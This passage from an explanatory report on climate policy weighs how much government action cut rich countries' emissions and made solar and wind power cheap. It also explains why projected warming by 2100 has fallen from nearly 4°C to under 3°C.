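Emissions can also fall because of recessions, mild winters or cheap gas. Le Quéré and colleagues tried to find out what lay behind the declines in 18 industrial countries, including the United States, whose emissions fell significantly between 2005 and 2015. They treated each country's emissions as a product of four numbers:

CO2 = energy used × fossil share of that energy × fossil fuel burned per unit of fossil energy delivered × CO2 per unit of fossil fuel

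In the median country, emissions fell by 2.4% a year. Fossil fuels' falling share of energy accounted for 47% of the decline, and lower energy use accounted for 36%. In the United States, the largest single cause was the switch from coal to gas, which fracking had made cheap.

The 36% is hard to credit to policy. The 18 economies were growing by only about 1% a year, and their energy use per unit of output was not falling noticeably faster than it had since the 1970s. Energy use therefore fell at least partly because growth was slow. There is better evidence that policy reduced the fossil share. Countries with more renewable energy policies reduced it further, with a correlation of −0.75 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). But in a comparison group of 31 fast-growing countries, the fossil share tended to rise more in those with more such policies. Le Quéré and colleagues infer that these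 countries were adding renewables to a growing energy supply without displacing fossil fuels.

These are correlations between trends and the number of policies, regardless of each policy's strength. A government that passes many renewable energy laws may also have a declining coal industry, for instance, and the study can't separate their effects. It also included only 18 countries, all of whose consumption emissions had fallen, so its finding that offshoring was minor applies to those countries but not necessarily to others.

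Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016, including those that had made no progress. They counted 1,092 laws and executive orders aimed at cutting emissions, and tested whether a country's CO2 emissions per unit of GDP fell after it passed one. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, worldwide trends such as cheaper technology, and changes in income, weather and the business cycle.

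Each additional law lowered emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. The effects compound, so a country with ten older laws would emit about 16% less than it would have without them. Acts of parliament accounted for most of the effect, while executive orders had no significant effect. Laws also worked better where courts and officials were reliable. The long-term reduction per law ranged from 0.27% in countries with the weakest rule of law to 2.43% in those with the strongest.

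Eskander and Fankhauser estimate that climate laws reduced global CO2 emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, or about 15%. Two-thirds of that reduction was in rich countries, where it was enough to hold emissions at roughly their 1999 level. climatechange.ie's *Guest post* on the G7, which builds on the same method, finds that CO2 emissions in those seven rich economies fell from 10.1 to 8.6 billion tonnes between 1999 and 2019, and attributes 1.3 billion tonnes of the fall to climate laws. Most of the effect came after 2009, three decades after the Charney report.

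The 5.9 billion tonnes saved in 2016 was more than the United States emitted that year. But the cumulative saving from 1999 to 2016 was about 38 billion tonnes, which avoids less than 0.02°C of warming by the IPCC's central estimate. If the 2016 saving continued every year until 2100, it would avoid about another 0.2°C. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) call the global response inadequate "but not as feeble as many people think" in a commentary on their results, *The impact of current climate policies on greenhouse gas emissions*. That seems about right if their estimate is correct.

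The method gives every law the same weight, and its estimate may be too high because countries that passed many laws may have been on course to decarbonise anyway. Almer and Winkler suspected the same mistake in the research on Kyoto. The estimate could also be too low, because the model removes worldwide trends and so leaves out the effect of early subsidies in a few countries that later made clean technology cheaper for everyone.

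Stechemesser and colleagues avoided some of these problems by starting with emissions and working back to policies. They collected about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. For each country, they examined emissions from electricity, industry, buildings and transport separately, using machine learning to find sudden drops below the level predicted from similar countries' emissions and the country's own economy and weather. They found 69 such drops, averaging 19%, and 63 of them occurred close to the date of at least one new or tightened policy. Those 63 drops totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2.

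Most of the breaks coincided with two or more policies. Many popular measures, such as subsidies and building codes, coincided with larger drops when governments combined them with other policies. In buildings, for example, bans and phase-outs of fossil heating coincided with drops of about 32% when combined with other policies and 13% alone. Taxes, which here include carbon markets, were the main exception, and often coincided with drops about as large when used alone.

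The study does not show that more than 1,400 policies failed. Its search could detect only large and fairly sudden drops in emissions, of at least 4.5% to 13%, so it would miss a policy that lowered them gradually. Many policies may also have worked as part of the same package.

However, the match between policies and 63 of the 69 breaks is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 1,500 policies are spread over 41 countries and four sectors, or about nine for each sector of each country, so a break in any given year will quite often be close to a policy by coincidence. The comparison with other countries makes it likely that something real happened in most of these cases, but it doesn't prove that the policy was responsible.

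The two global estimates are far apart, partly because they measure different things. Eskander and Fankhauser tried to capture the effect of every law, including slow effects that Stechemesser and colleagues could not detect. The lower estimate covers only the clearest successes. The higher one depends on a statistical model being right about what would have happened in 133 countries without those laws.

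The more recent *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger number, but it measures something different. It estimates that the world would have emitted 10.3 billion tonnes more CO2 in 2025 without clean electricity. Policy accounts for only some of that difference, and how much depends on why the technology became cheap enough to build.

Together, the studies make it likely that climate policy caused a substantial part of the decline in rich countries' emissions, especially after about 2009. They don't establish precisely how much, and slow growth and cheap gas clearly helped.

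### Why the world total did not fall

In 2000 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan together emitted about 11.5 billion tonnes of fossil CO2. By 2025 their emissions had fallen to about 8.7 billion tonnes. Over the same period, emissions from the rest of the world roughly doubled, from 14 billion tonnes to nearly 30 billion. This increase was more than five times the rich economies' cut, and China accounted for more than half of the increase.

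Rich countries now have less influence on world emissions because their share has shrunk. The 40 economies with falling emissions produce 26% of the total. If they all cut their emissions by 2.4% a year, the median rate Le Quéré and colleagues found, that would lower world emissions by about 0.6% a year. Growth of 0.85% a year in the other countries' emissions would cancel this out.

The Global Carbon Project, the research network that compiles the yearly carbon accounts, projects in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that emissions will fall in 2026 by 1.3% in the United States, 1.5% in the European Union and 1% in Japan. Together these falls would lower the world total by a little under 0.3%, but a 4.4% rise in India would add about 0.35%, more than offsetting them.

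Blaming poorer countries for this would be unfair, since most of them still emit much less per person than the United States. But rich countries have shown only that a wealthy economy can grow while its emissions fall, not yet that this is enough to bring down the global total.

These countries are also cutting emissions too slowly to meet their own targets. At 2.4% a year, emissions would fall by about 45% in 25 years, whereas Britain, the European Union and Japan have all promised net zero by 2050. Stoddard and colleagues estimate that wealthy countries would need to cut emissions by more than 10% a year, over four times as fast, to meet the Paris goals fairly. The decline is not steady either. For 2025, the Global Carbon Project projected that emissions would rise by 1.9% in the United States and 0.4% in the European Union, partly because of cold weather.

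Even Britain's emissions are now falling more slowly. Evans and Nam calculate that they must fall by an average of 15 million tonnes a year to reach net zero by 2050, and by 22 million a year to meet the country's pledge for 2035. They fell by an average of 15 million a year over the past decade, but by only 9 million in 2025, and the official estimate of the 2025 fall is lower still. Britain has no more coal power stations to close, so further cuts have to come mainly from cars, home heating and farming, where the government needs millions of households to change what they buy. Electric vehicles already save more than 7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, but heat pumps save only about 0.7 million.

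## 1973 to 2026: how solar and wind power became cheap

Rich countries cut their emissions partly by replacing coal with wind and solar power, and the rest of the world now builds more of both than they do. Solar panels cost about $29 per watt of capacity in 1980 (in 2015 dollars), about $1 by 2012, and around 10 cents by 2025. Cheap solar and wind are probably the best evidence that the response to climate warnings was a partial success. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people paid to lower the cost because of the warnings or for other reasons.

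### The learning curve

Many manufactured goods get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total quantity ever made doubles. Economists write this as a learning curve:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative output ÷ initial cumulative output)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, which is the fraction of the cost saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

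Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of a typical panel at $4.08 per watt in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. The world had made roughly 1.5 gigawatts of panels by the end of 2001 and 100 gigawatts by the end of 2012. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor.) So:

b = ln(4.08 ÷ 1.08) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 1.5) = 1.33 ÷ 4.20 = 0.32

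learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.32) = 20%

Output doubled about six times in those 11 years, and each doubling cut the cost by 20%. Researchers usually quote the same figure for the whole period since the 1970s, but the rate has varied. From 1980 to 2001 it was closer to 27%, and after 2012 prices fell much faster than that 20% rate implies. Roughly five more doublings should have brought the cost down to about 36 cents by 2025, but it fell to 10. Part of that gap exists because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

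Early doublings of total production are also cheap. Around 1980, the world had made only about 20 megawatts of panels, and doubling that total would have cost roughly half a billion dollars. By 2012, a doubling cost about $100 billion. A single government could therefore bring the price down a long way at the start, if it had some reason to buy electricity that was still expensive.

### Who bought the panels, and why

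Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, argue that technologies like solar come out of public research, subsidised early sales and then mass production. They draw on Gregory Nemet's book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), which describes how one country after another supported solar for a while, usually for its own reasons.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The US space programme was the first serious customer, starting with the Vanguard 1 satellite in 1958. It bought the cells to power satellites after their batteries ran down, not for the climate, and because of the Cold War it hardly cared what they cost.

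To improve energy security after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the US government paid for solar research and bought panels in batches, with stricter specifications each time. In June 1979, a month before the Charney panel met, President Carter set a goal of getting 20% of US energy from solar and other renewable sources by 2000, and said that "no one can ever embargo the sun". The Reagan administration then cut the programme, and oil prices collapsed in 1986, which removed most of the remaining urgency.

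Japan, which imports nearly all its oil, also began a solar programme after the embargo but kept it going when oil became cheap. Japanese electronics companies found a small unsubsidised market for solar cells in pocket calculators. In 1994 the government began paying about half the cost of rooftop systems, then reduced the subsidy each year until it ended in 2005. By then, about 250,000 homes had a system. The main motives were energy security and the hope of creating an export industry, though climate was a supporting reason by the 1990s.

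Germany is the clearest case of a government acting on the warnings. Its renewable energy law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for ordinary power, and customers covered the cost through their bills. The law's stated purpose was to protect the climate and the environment. Its supporters also wanted to create jobs and to replace nuclear power, which many Germans had opposed since the Chernobyl accident. But oil generated hardly any of Germany's electricity, so energy security can't explain much of the policy.

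Many economists thought the German scheme was a waste of money. Manuel Frondel and colleagues calculated in 2010 that solar subsidies cost over €700 for each tonne of CO2 avoided, when companies could buy a permit to emit a tonne for under €20. The subsidies were a very expensive way to cut German emissions, but the calculation left out most of their benefit, which went to people in other countries who later bought cheap panels.

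Much of the German money went to Chinese factories. The founder of Suntech, one of the first large Chinese manufacturers, had trained in Australia, and the city of Wuxi helped finance the company in 2001 because it wanted industry. For several years Chinese firms exported nearly everything they made. When European governments cut their subsidies, the Chinese government created a domestic market by guaranteeing prices for solar power from 2011. China's share of every main stage of panel manufacturing now exceeds 80%. China's main motive was industrial policy, followed by energy security and air pollution, and climate probably mattered less than any of these until recently.

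Wind power has a similar history on a smaller scale. Denmark subsidised turbines after the oil shocks, when it depended heavily on imported oil and had a strong anti-nuclear movement. Californian tax credits gave Danish manufacturers an export market in the 1980s. Germany guaranteed prices for wind power from 1991, and China later built more turbines than any other country.

### What made the panels cheaper

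A learning curve relates cost to output but does not show why cost falls. Some of the relationship exists because cheaper panels sell better, which raises output. To find out why solar panels became cheaper, Kavlak and her colleagues added the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divided the total by the power of the panels that passed inspection to get the cost per watt. They collected figures for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

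The savings are difficult to divide among causes because everything improved at once, and a given improvement saves more when panels are expensive. A gain in efficiency that takes 10% off the cost was worth nearly $3 per watt in 1980 and about 11 cents in 2012. To account for this, the method multiplies a kind of average cost over each period by the logarithm of the improvement. Efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The average cost for that period is about $12.30 per watt, and ln(13 ÷ 8) is 0.49, so better efficiency saved about $6, or 24% of the total fall of $25.

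| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer defective panels | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

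Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these causes by the activity behind them. They attributed the changes in efficiency, wafer size and silicon use to research and development, which makes it the most important activity over the whole period. After 2001, economies of scale became nearly as important. The typical factory had grown from producing 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of workers and managers getting better at a routine, mattered much less.

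They estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices, accounted for roughly 60% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. This figure combines the effects of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of all research, assuming that companies did half the research and did it because they expected to sell more panels. If companies did only a quarter of it, the figure would be nearer 45%. It may also be too high because they credit policy with sales that needed no subsidy, such as panels for remote telephone equipment, which were a large part of the market in the 1980s and 1990s. Still, public laboratories account for much of the remainder, so a large majority of the fall probably depended on governments in some way.

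Solar power became cheap partly through luck. For decades, solar companies made panels from wafers that computer chip manufacturers had rejected, and so benefited from an industry that others had paid for. The chip industry used more purified silicon than they did until around 2006.

### Almost everyone underestimated solar

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mainly rich countries on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early, and by the end of 2025 it had roughly ten times the projected amount. Year after year, the agency's outlooks showed annual installations levelling off, but installations rose again.

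The IEA's defence is that these projections showed what would happen under existing policies, or modest extensions of them, and were not forecasts. Governments kept adding new policies. That is fair, and it implies that policy after 2009 made a large difference. But the modellers also underestimated how fast costs would fall. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s and found that on average they had costs falling by 2.6% a year, with none above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or 80% over a decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

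Anyone deciding in 2009 whether the response to climate change was working would have relied on underestimates like these. The harsh verdict on the first 30 years was reasonable given what people could measure, but it did not account for an investment that was about to pay off. Forecasters still have not entirely caught up. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that solar, batteries and electric vehicles are still spreading faster than expected.

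### Costs and deployment now

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives the average cost of electricity from new projects as $33 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind, $44 for large solar plants and $78 for offshore wind. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel alternative.

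These averages spread a plant's lifetime cost over its lifetime output, and don't account for the fact that solar plants produce nothing at night. Large battery systems, which can store solar power for the night, cost around $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, nearly a third less than in 2024 and about 95% less than in 2010. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that solar plants with enough storage to supply power around the clock now cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in very sunny regions. New coal power in China costs $70 to $85, and new gas power more than $100. Supplying solar power around the clock is harder in cloudier places with dark winters.

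The steepest falls in the cost of solar and wind may be over. Dardour and colleagues expect costs to keep falling to 2035, but more slowly, and investment in clean technology factories has roughly halved since 2023. In many poorer countries, the main obstacle to building solar and wind is now high interest rates. These projects need nearly all their money at the start, so high rates raise their costs more than those of gas plants, whose operators buy fuel as they go.

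Deployment is still growing fast. The IEA counted a record 800 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems. IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar provided more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy supply, the largest contribution from any source. Clean electricity generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the 849 terawatt-hour growth in electricity demand, and renewables reached 33.8% of all electricity generation, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported by Newsday. Sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, exceeded 20 million, or about one in four new cars (Electrek, 2026).

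But most of the world's energy isn't electricity. The Energy Transitions Commission calculates that clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in total energy demand in 2025, and fossil fuels supplied much of the rest.

### Why emissions have not begun a lasting fall

Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues found that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. They published the finding in *Nature Climate Change* alongside the 2026 carbon budget, and Carbon Brief summarises it in *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

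The calculation compares two changes. One is how much emissions would grow because economies are expanding and using energy differently, if solar, wind and electric vehicles stopped spreading. The other is how much additional CO2 those technologies will avoid. 央广网's *《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示：2026年全球二氧化碳排放量将暂时下降* (2026), a Chinese state radio report on the paper, gives the projections for 2025 to 2028:

| Billion tonnes of CO2 a year, change from 2025 to 2028 | Current trend | Faster deployment |
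|---|---|---|
| Added by economic growth and changing energy use | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Avoided by more solar, wind and electric vehicles | 1.64 | 2.0 |
| Share offset | 64% | about 80% |
| Remaining increase | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The remaining 0.95 billion tonnes is about 2.5% of current fossil emissions. Over three years, emissions would therefore grow by 0.8% a year, the same rate as between 2019 and 2025. In the scenario with faster deployment, emissions still rise, but more slowly. To stop the increase, the three technologies would have to avoid nearly 60% more additional CO2 than they will on the current trend, unless demand grows less or countries make other cuts.

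The two-thirds figure is a share of emissions, though people sometimes misreport it as a share of energy. It can exceed the Energy Transitions Commission's 40% because a coal plant wastes more than half the heat it produces, so one unit of solar electricity can replace two or three units of energy from coal.

To calculate avoided emissions, analysts have to assume what would have generated the electricity instead. The paper estimates that solar and wind together avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. They generated roughly 5,500 terawatt-hours that year, so each megawatt-hour avoided about 0.75 tonnes. That is between what a gas plant and a coal plant emit per megawatt-hour, which seems reasonable if solar and wind replaced a mix of the two. Electric vehicles avoided only 0.19 billion tonnes, because most cars on the road still burn petrol or diesel and some of the electricity that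 charges electric cars comes from coal.

Other published estimates for 2025 range from 3 billion tonnes (the IEA) to 10.3 billion (Deng and colleagues), largely because they count different things. The IEA counts only technologies deployed since 2019, while Dardour and colleagues credit all renewables with 8.4 billion. The larger totals are a poor measure of what the climate warnings achieved, because renewables include hydroelectric dams that governments built long before CO2 emissions became a public concern.

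Fossil emissions will probably fall slightly in 2026. The Global Carbon Project projects a 0.4% drop, with a range from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise. The drop comes from oil, which is scarce and expensive because the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz. Coal emissions are still rising, by 0.6%. The researchers do not treat the drop as a peak, and it could reverse when the oil shortage ends.

Electricity demand may also grow faster than the projections assume. The University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* describes research warning that data centres and cooling could soon make demand grow faster than clean power again. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* reports a somewhat more optimistic analysis by Ember, in which fossil fuel generation levels off and then declines steadily from the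 early 2030s if recent trends continue.

### How much of this was a response to the warnings?

Most of the buyers had reasons other than climate change. The Americans and the Japanese wanted to depend less on imported oil, and Chinese cities wanted factories. If solar counts as a response to climate warnings only where climate was the main motive, the German subsidies and later ones elsewhere in Europe qualify, but little else does before about 2010.

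Those subsidies came at an important time, though. Nearly 90% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012, measured in dollars, happened before 2001, but at $4 per watt, solar was still far too expensive to compete with coal. The later fall from $4 to $1 mattered most, and Germany was the largest market in most of those years. Larger factories were the biggest single cause of that later fall, and companies would hardly have built them without customers.

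Energy security alone might not have made solar power cheap. American support shrank in the 1980s once oil was plentiful, and Japan's programme was too small to bring solar's costs down to the level of coal. Keeping the market growing through the cheap-oil years around 2000 required a motive that did not depend on the price of oil, and Germany's was largely concern about the climate and opposition to nuclear power. Nobody can say how long solar would have taken to become cheap without that motive. China might have chosen to build the industry anyway, but it would have had to find or pay for its first customers itself, probably some years later.

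It was also partly luck that public funding helped make solar so much cheaper. Governments spent heavily on nuclear power too, and in several countries it became more expensive as they built more of it. Capturing CO2 from power stations has had public funding for decades and is still rare. Solar panels are small and nearly identical, and factories make them by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve the process. Some of the people who voted for the German law hoped to make solar cheap by creating a mass market, but few could have known that costs would fall by more than 90%.

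Since about 2015, self-interest has been the main reason for adopting clean energy in much of the world. Pakistan's solar share of electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, so the government cancelled shipments of liquefied gas, according to IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*. When the Hormuz crisis cut oil supplies in 2026, China's use of oil for transport fell by 16% in the second quarter from a year earlier. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, names electric vehicles and public transport as key factors. Families in Lahore who put panels on their roofs mostly want to lower their bills and get through power cuts, and would do it even if they had never heard of climate change. But the panels are cheap partly because German electricity customers, among others, paid for expensive ones 20 years earlier.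 So the claim that the world would have moved to clean energy anyway is much more convincing for the years after 2015 than for the years when solar still needed subsidies.

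## 2009 to 2026: projected warming falls from about 4°C to under 3°C

As solar and wind power spread and coal use grew more slowly, analysts lowered their estimates of future warming. Under the policies in force when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for nearly 4°C by 2100. Under the policies in force in late 2026, it is heading for a little under 3°C. This drop is probably the best reason to think the warnings did some good. But some people measure it from a starting point that was too high, and experts disagree about how much of it came from people's efforts.

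### How analysts turn policies into a temperature

Analysts start by estimating how the laws and programmes each large country has already adopted will affect its emissions over the next decade or so. *UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025), an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, describes how the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does this. UNEP's 2025 report counted policies that governments had adopted by November 2024, as well as policy reversals that the United States had announced by September 2025. The estimates are uncertain even over a few years. UNEP expected China's annual emissions to peak in 2025 and then fall by 0.3 to 1.4 billion tonnes by 2030.

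Governments have hardly any policies for the 2080s, so analysts must then extend the emissions projections to 2100. UNEP assumes that governments will keep making about as much effort after 2035 as before. This is a judgement, and the projected warming depends heavily on it because 65 of the century's remaining 74 years come after 2035.

Finally, analysts put the emissions into a climate model. The large models that simulate winds and ocean currents take too much computing time to run for every set of policies, so analysts use a much simpler one, usually FaIR. Its few equations link emissions to the gases in the air, the gases to extra heating, and the heating to temperature. Researchers run it many times with different settings. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, used 841 versions of it, all of which fit the warming observed so far, the heat the oceans have absorbed,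 and the IPCC's assessment of how strongly the planet responds to CO2. Their median warming for a doubling of CO2 is 3°C, the same as Charney's estimate, and 90% of them give between 2.0°C and 5.1°C.

In a scenario based on 2025 policies, median projected warming by 2100 is 2.9°C, and 90% of the runs fall between 2.2°C and 3.9°C. This range covers uncertainty about the climate but not about what governments will do.

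A rough hand calculation comes within 0.2°C of the median. In this scenario people emit about 2.8 trillion tonnes of CO2 from 2024 to 2100. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, those emissions add nearly 1.3°C to the 1.4°C of warming that has already happened, for a total of about 2.7°C. Methane and other pollutants probably account for most of the difference.

Published figures also follow different conventions. Climate Action Tracker, a group of analysts that has published projections since 2009, reports the median, which warming is as likely to exceed as not. UNEP's headline figure is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, which is about 0.2°C higher than the median, judging by the spread of Hausfather's runs. UNEP's current 2.8°C therefore corresponds to a median of about 2.6°C, slightly lower than Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C.

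### The projections since 2015

The table gives projected warming by 2100 in degrees Celsius, by the year of the projection. UNEP calculated its figure for 2015 later.

| | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| UNEP, current policies | just below 4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| UNEP, national pledges | | 2.6–2.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.6 |

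Small changes in these figures mean little. UNEP's current-policy projection fell by 0.3°C in one year, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that to changes in method. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) raised its current-policy figure from 2.6°C in 2025 to 2.7°C, the same as in 2021 to 2024. The group says most of this increase came from updated historical data and more precise policy projections rather than major policy changes. Its range for current policies is 2.2°C to 3.4°C, so a change of 0.1°C is well within the uncertainty.

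The earlier fall, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.7°C by 2021, is much larger than these corrections. Analysts revised their energy and climate models over those years, which may explain some of the fall. But growth in global greenhouse gas emissions also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year over the following decade, according to UNEP's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, the world would have emitted about 5 billion tonnes more in 2025. UNEP adds that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago.

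Pledges for the next decade would make little difference to projected warming. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.6°C if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035, only 0.1°C less than under current policies. It projects 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they meet every target they have announced, including all the net-zero ones. Most of the further reduction therefore depends on promises that future governments would have to keep. Pledges and targets together account for nearly half of the 1.7°C fall from the 3.6°C projected in 2015 to the 1.9°C of today's most optimistic scenario.

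UNEP's projection of warming under countries' pledges rose in 2026. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, attributes the rise to the United States' formal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which removed its pledge from the calculation, and to revised estimates of past emissions. UNEP now projects only 0.2°C less warming under pledges than under current policies, compared with 0.3°C to 0.5°C less in 2025.

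### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Public arguments about the fall in projected warming often start from the RCP8.5 scenario, which never represented current policies. Modellers published it in 2011 as one of four scenarios for experiments with climate models. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100 in watts per square metre, a little over twice the heating from a doubling of CO2. To reach that level, the modellers assumed that annual CO2 emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would rise about fivefold. Late in the century, people in the scenario make vehicle fuel from coal because oil has run out.

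RCP8.5 was an extreme baseline scenario, meaning one with no climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues explain that its emissions were at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. Some other baselines had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a scenario with about half as much extra heating. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, RCP8.5 was originally described as a "very high baseline emission scenario", with warming of nearly 5°C by 2100.

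This future was easier to imagine in 2011 than it is now. Global emissions had risen by 30% in ten years, clean energy was expensive, and hardly anyone drove an electric car.

Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Scientists also had a good reason to run an extreme scenario, since the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation. But readers of these studies could easily mistake a worst case for a forecast.

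In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. If not, the scenario had been unrealistic from the start. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought that outcome had become less plausible each year as clean energy became cheaper and coal use levelled off.

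The scenario's newer version, SSP5-8.5, lasted until April 2026, when Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues left it out of the scenarios for the next round of climate models, CMIP7. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), they wrote that its emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. This is closer to the second objection than to the first, because it implies that the world has changed since 2011.

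On 17 May 2026, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" and wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He was mistaken. The committee that dropped the scenario works for an international research programme and is separate from the IPCC, though the IPCC will use its scenarios. It had also changed its view of how much people might emit, not of how much those emissions would warm the planet. There were still some grounds for complaint, because scientists and journalists had for years described an extreme scenario as the expected one. Hausfather and colleagues find the complaint ironic coming from Trump, because his administration is trying to slow clean energy and keep coal plants open.

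### The new scenarios

The scenario team released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. The next table gives Hausfather's results for the seven new scenarios and for SSP5-8.5, all from the same simple climate model. The emissions are net totals from 2024 to 2100, in billions of tonnes of CO2, and the ranges cover 90% of the model runs.

| Scenario | What happens | CO2 emitted | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
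|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | Fossil fuel use grows rapidly | about 7,600 | 4.7 |
| High | Governments roll back current policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
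| Low | Governments aim to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then large removals of CO2 | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Cuts as fast as seems plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

Medium is the scenario closest to a current-policy projection. It leaves out pledges and any net-zero targets that governments have not put into law. Van Vuuren and colleagues caution that it should not be treated as the most likely future. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and acknowledge that plausibility is subjective. They designed High to be "as high as plausible", so they expect it to be less likely than the scenarios in the middle.

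Hausfather also ran the top scenario from each earlier generation through FaIR, and got 4.6°C for the one published in 2000, 4.9°C for RCP8.5, and about 4.6°C for SSP5-8.5. Expectations about coal and solar changed a good deal between 2000 and the late 2010s, but the highest scenario stayed at about the same level until 2026. Some of the sudden drop to 3.3°C therefore reflects earlier changes that modellers had been slow to include.

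None of the seven scenarios describes a world without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped such baselines and start from today's policies, which governments could strengthen or weaken. This makes sense for planning, but nobody can use the new set to work out how much the response to climate change has achieved. People who want to estimate that have to go back to the old baselines and decide which of them to believe.

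### How much of the fall did people achieve?

In May 2026, the gap between RCP8.5 and the provisional version of Medium was 1.7°C. Hausfather, Peters and their co-author Piers Forster attribute about 0.7°C of that to real progress and the remaining 1°C to RCP8.5 having been too high as a starting point. To estimate the progress, they ran the baselines in the database that the IPCC compiled for its 2022 report through FaIR. Average warming in 2100 came to about 3.5°C, compared with 2.8°C in provisional Medium.

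They acknowledge that this 3.5°C baseline is only an estimate, but note that the IEA and Climate Action Tracker published similar figures, 3.5°C and 3.6°C, before the Paris Agreement. The final version of Medium is slightly warmer than the provisional one, at 2.9°C, which would reduce their estimate of the drop in projected warming to about 0.6°C.

A database's average can differ from the most likely outcome because it depends partly on how many scenarios each modelling team submitted, and because teams can share a mistake. If most teams assumed too much coal, as several critics believe, the 0.7°C is an overestimate.

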